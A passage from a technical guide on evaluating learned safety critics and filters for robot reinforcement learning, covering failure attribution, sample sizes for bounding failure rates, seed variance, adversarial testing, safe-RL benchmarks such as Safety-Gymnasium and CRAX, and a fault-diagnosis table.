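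Their reward curves leave out every episode with a violation, so that frequent violations don't lower a method's curve. A robot that crashes in nine of ten episodes but earns a high reward in the tenth would therefore have a high curve. On the surgical robot, some curves come from only one of the three training runs, because the other runs had violations.

A filter can prevent failures just by slowing the robot down. To check this, the designer can run a second filter that vetoes the same share of proposals at random and uses the same fallback. If the random filter prevents as many failures as the real one, the critic's scores contribute nothing.

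For the failures that remain, the designer should record whether the fallback was already in control. In Recovery RL's tests with the learned recovery policy, it was in control for 83% of failures in the maze, 72% in the maze with camera images and 55% in the block task with a moving obstacle. The version that plans its recovery was in control for only 27% of failures in that block task. Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute these failures to the recovery policy even if the critic triggered it too late, so the critic may still be at fault when the share is high. The number of steps between the takeover and the failure helps to separate the two causes, because a takeover one step before a crash suggests a late critic, while one 20 steps before suggests a weak fallback.

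### How many attempts are enough

If a robot fails with probability $p$ per attempt, it completes $n$ independent attempts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 0.05. For small $p$ it is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. As in the earlier examples, 300 attempts without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. A claim of 0.1% takes 3,000. If each attempt lasts ten seconds, that is 50 minutes of walking for the first claim and more than eight hours for the second. A failure rate of 1% would still allow 86 falls in a day of continuous attempts. Any change to the policy, the critic or the threshold starts the count again.

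Comparing two filters takes even more data. If one fails in 1% of attempts and the other in 0.5%, the designer needs about 4,700 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These attempts test only one trained policy. Training again with a different random seed may produce a worse one. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 73% chance that three runs will produce none, and a 35% chance that ten runs will produce none. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

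Estimating an average score takes fewer runs than estimating the rate of a rare failure, but more than many papers use. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrowed as they added seeds. The interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so a small spread across three runs can be due to chance.

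### Changed conditions

A critic that passes these tests may have learned to predict danger only in situations its robot usually encounters. The designer should next keep the critic fixed and change the task, for instance by moving the goal so that the shortest path runs along a ledge. Noise, pushes and slippery floors need separate tests at several strengths. If failures become more frequent while the scores stay the same, the critic is not detecting the change. Scores and vetoes that rise with the danger show that the critic is at least responding to it.

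How two critics compare can depend on the disturbance used to test them. Ju and colleagues also trained walking policies with either their horizon critic or SafeFall, an existing fall predictor, in the filter. The two sets of policies were about equally robust to noise in the actions, which alone would have suggested that the horizon critic's much earlier warnings hardly matter. Under pushes, especially on uneven ground, the policies trained with the horizon critic did better.

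In the hardest test, the designer trains a second policy in simulation to find the critic's errors. This policy receives a reward of 1 for every failure it causes using only actions that the filter passes. If the task policy fails in 0.5% of attempts and the second policy in 40%, the low rate depends on which actions the task policy tends to choose, and these may change with further training. Some of the second policy's failures may come from risks that the threshold permits, so the designer should look for actions whose measured risk is far above the critic's score. These actions are also useful new training data. Oh and colleagues' test is similar, but their learned opponent disturbs the robot instead of choosing its actions.

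A version that needs less compute finds the action with the lowest risk score in each recorded state and executes it in the simulator. The critic's scores can be well calibrated for ordinary actions but far too low for these. If neither search finds an error, both may have been too weak to find one, since only a formal proof can rule errors out.

### Benchmarks and what their costs measure

Most published comparisons use shared simulated tasks. The best known are in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extends OpenAI's Safety Gym. Robots drive to goals, push boxes, press buttons or run. They incur costs for entering hazard zones, touching pillars, displacing fragile vases, leaving a permitted area or moving too fast. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that the scale of the cost depends on the task, so a cost of 10 can mean more danger in one task than in another. *Provably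 Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test safety filters.

The CRAX benchmark is modeled partly on Safety-Gymnasium but runs on graphics processors. On three tasks the two share, its peak simulation speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Its costs cover hazards, speed, height, forbidden ground contact and leaving the permitted area. Some are 0 or 1 per step, while others grow with the size of the violation. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. A robot can meet that limit and still enter a hazard in every episode, so a "safe" policy may fail often. They evaluate each policy on 128 episodes. Even with no violations in any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of episodes with a violation would be about 2.3%.

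Other benchmarks measure different kinds of harm. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) covers planning problems from operations research with explicit costs, and *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage during robot manipulation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) favors Safe-Control-Gym. Ji and colleagues write that it lets designers set constraints and disturb a robot's inputs, state and physical properties. That makes it a natural choice for the tests under changed conditions.

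### Independent comparisons

CRAX compares seven constrained methods across 24 combinations of task and difficulty. All seven change how the policy learns, and none uses a critic to veto single actions. No method was best on every combination. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adaptive penalty, was safe in 96% of them but had the best safe reward in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty when the policy exceeds the limit, had the best safe reward in eight but was safe in only 71%. These rankings can change with a single setting. On a box-pushing task, reducing the permitted size of each policy update raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, above the previous best constrained method.

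Test results also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementations of several algorithms with earlier ones. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, constrained policy optimization had a cost of 1.10 times the limit in their implementation and 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit in two others. On CarButton1, another algorithm, FOCOPS, had a cost of 1.21 times the limit in their implementation and 6.02 times in the original, which also earned far more reward. Differences this large can easily exceed the improvement reported for a new method.

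Averaging over tasks can hide violations too. In one set of results for six speed-limited tasks, a Lagrangian version of the algorithm TRPO has an average cost of 0.98 times the limit. Its cost for the humanoid robot is 2.38 times the limit, but low costs on other tasks bring the average down.

Most published comparisons of critics that veto actions come from researchers who are also proposing their own method. Bethell and colleagues' comparison of plain and conservative critics is one example. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with SQRL, but gave SQRL the discount and threshold they had tuned for Recovery RL. Other values might have suited SQRL better. An independent replication would need to tune each method separately, with an equal budget, and count the failures during that tuning.

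### Tracing a fault to its cause

Different faults can produce the same failure rate, but they usually produce different patterns in the records. The table lists common symptoms, each with a likely cause and a way to check for it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The filter vetoes everything | Scores that are too high, or a threshold that is too low | Execute vetoed actions in simulation and compare the observed risk with the scores |
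| Scores climb far above 1 | A Bellman target that keeps adding cost after a failure | Confirm that the target for a failed state is exactly 1 |
| Failures follow low scores throughout | No similar failures in the training data | Find the most similar recorded failures and see how close they are |
| Scores rise only just before a failure | A discount that is too low or a horizon that is too short | Compare the warning time with the time the robot needs to recover |
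| Failures occur although the fallback is already active | A late alarm or a weak fallback | Count the steps since the takeover, then restart from there with a stronger planner |
| Calibration is good on recorded actions but poor on executed ones | A policy or resampling step that selects the critic's errors | Measure calibration again on actions that the filter chose to pass |
| Failures return late in training | Old failures that have left the buffer, or a policy that has entered new states | Test the current critic on a saved set of early failures |
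| Vetoes of the same action come and go | A critic that predicts the behavior of a policy that its own vetoes change | Freeze the filter while retraining the critic and see whether the scores settle |
| The robot is safe only with the filter on | A task policy that relies on corrections | Track the share of changed actions and test without the filter in simulation |
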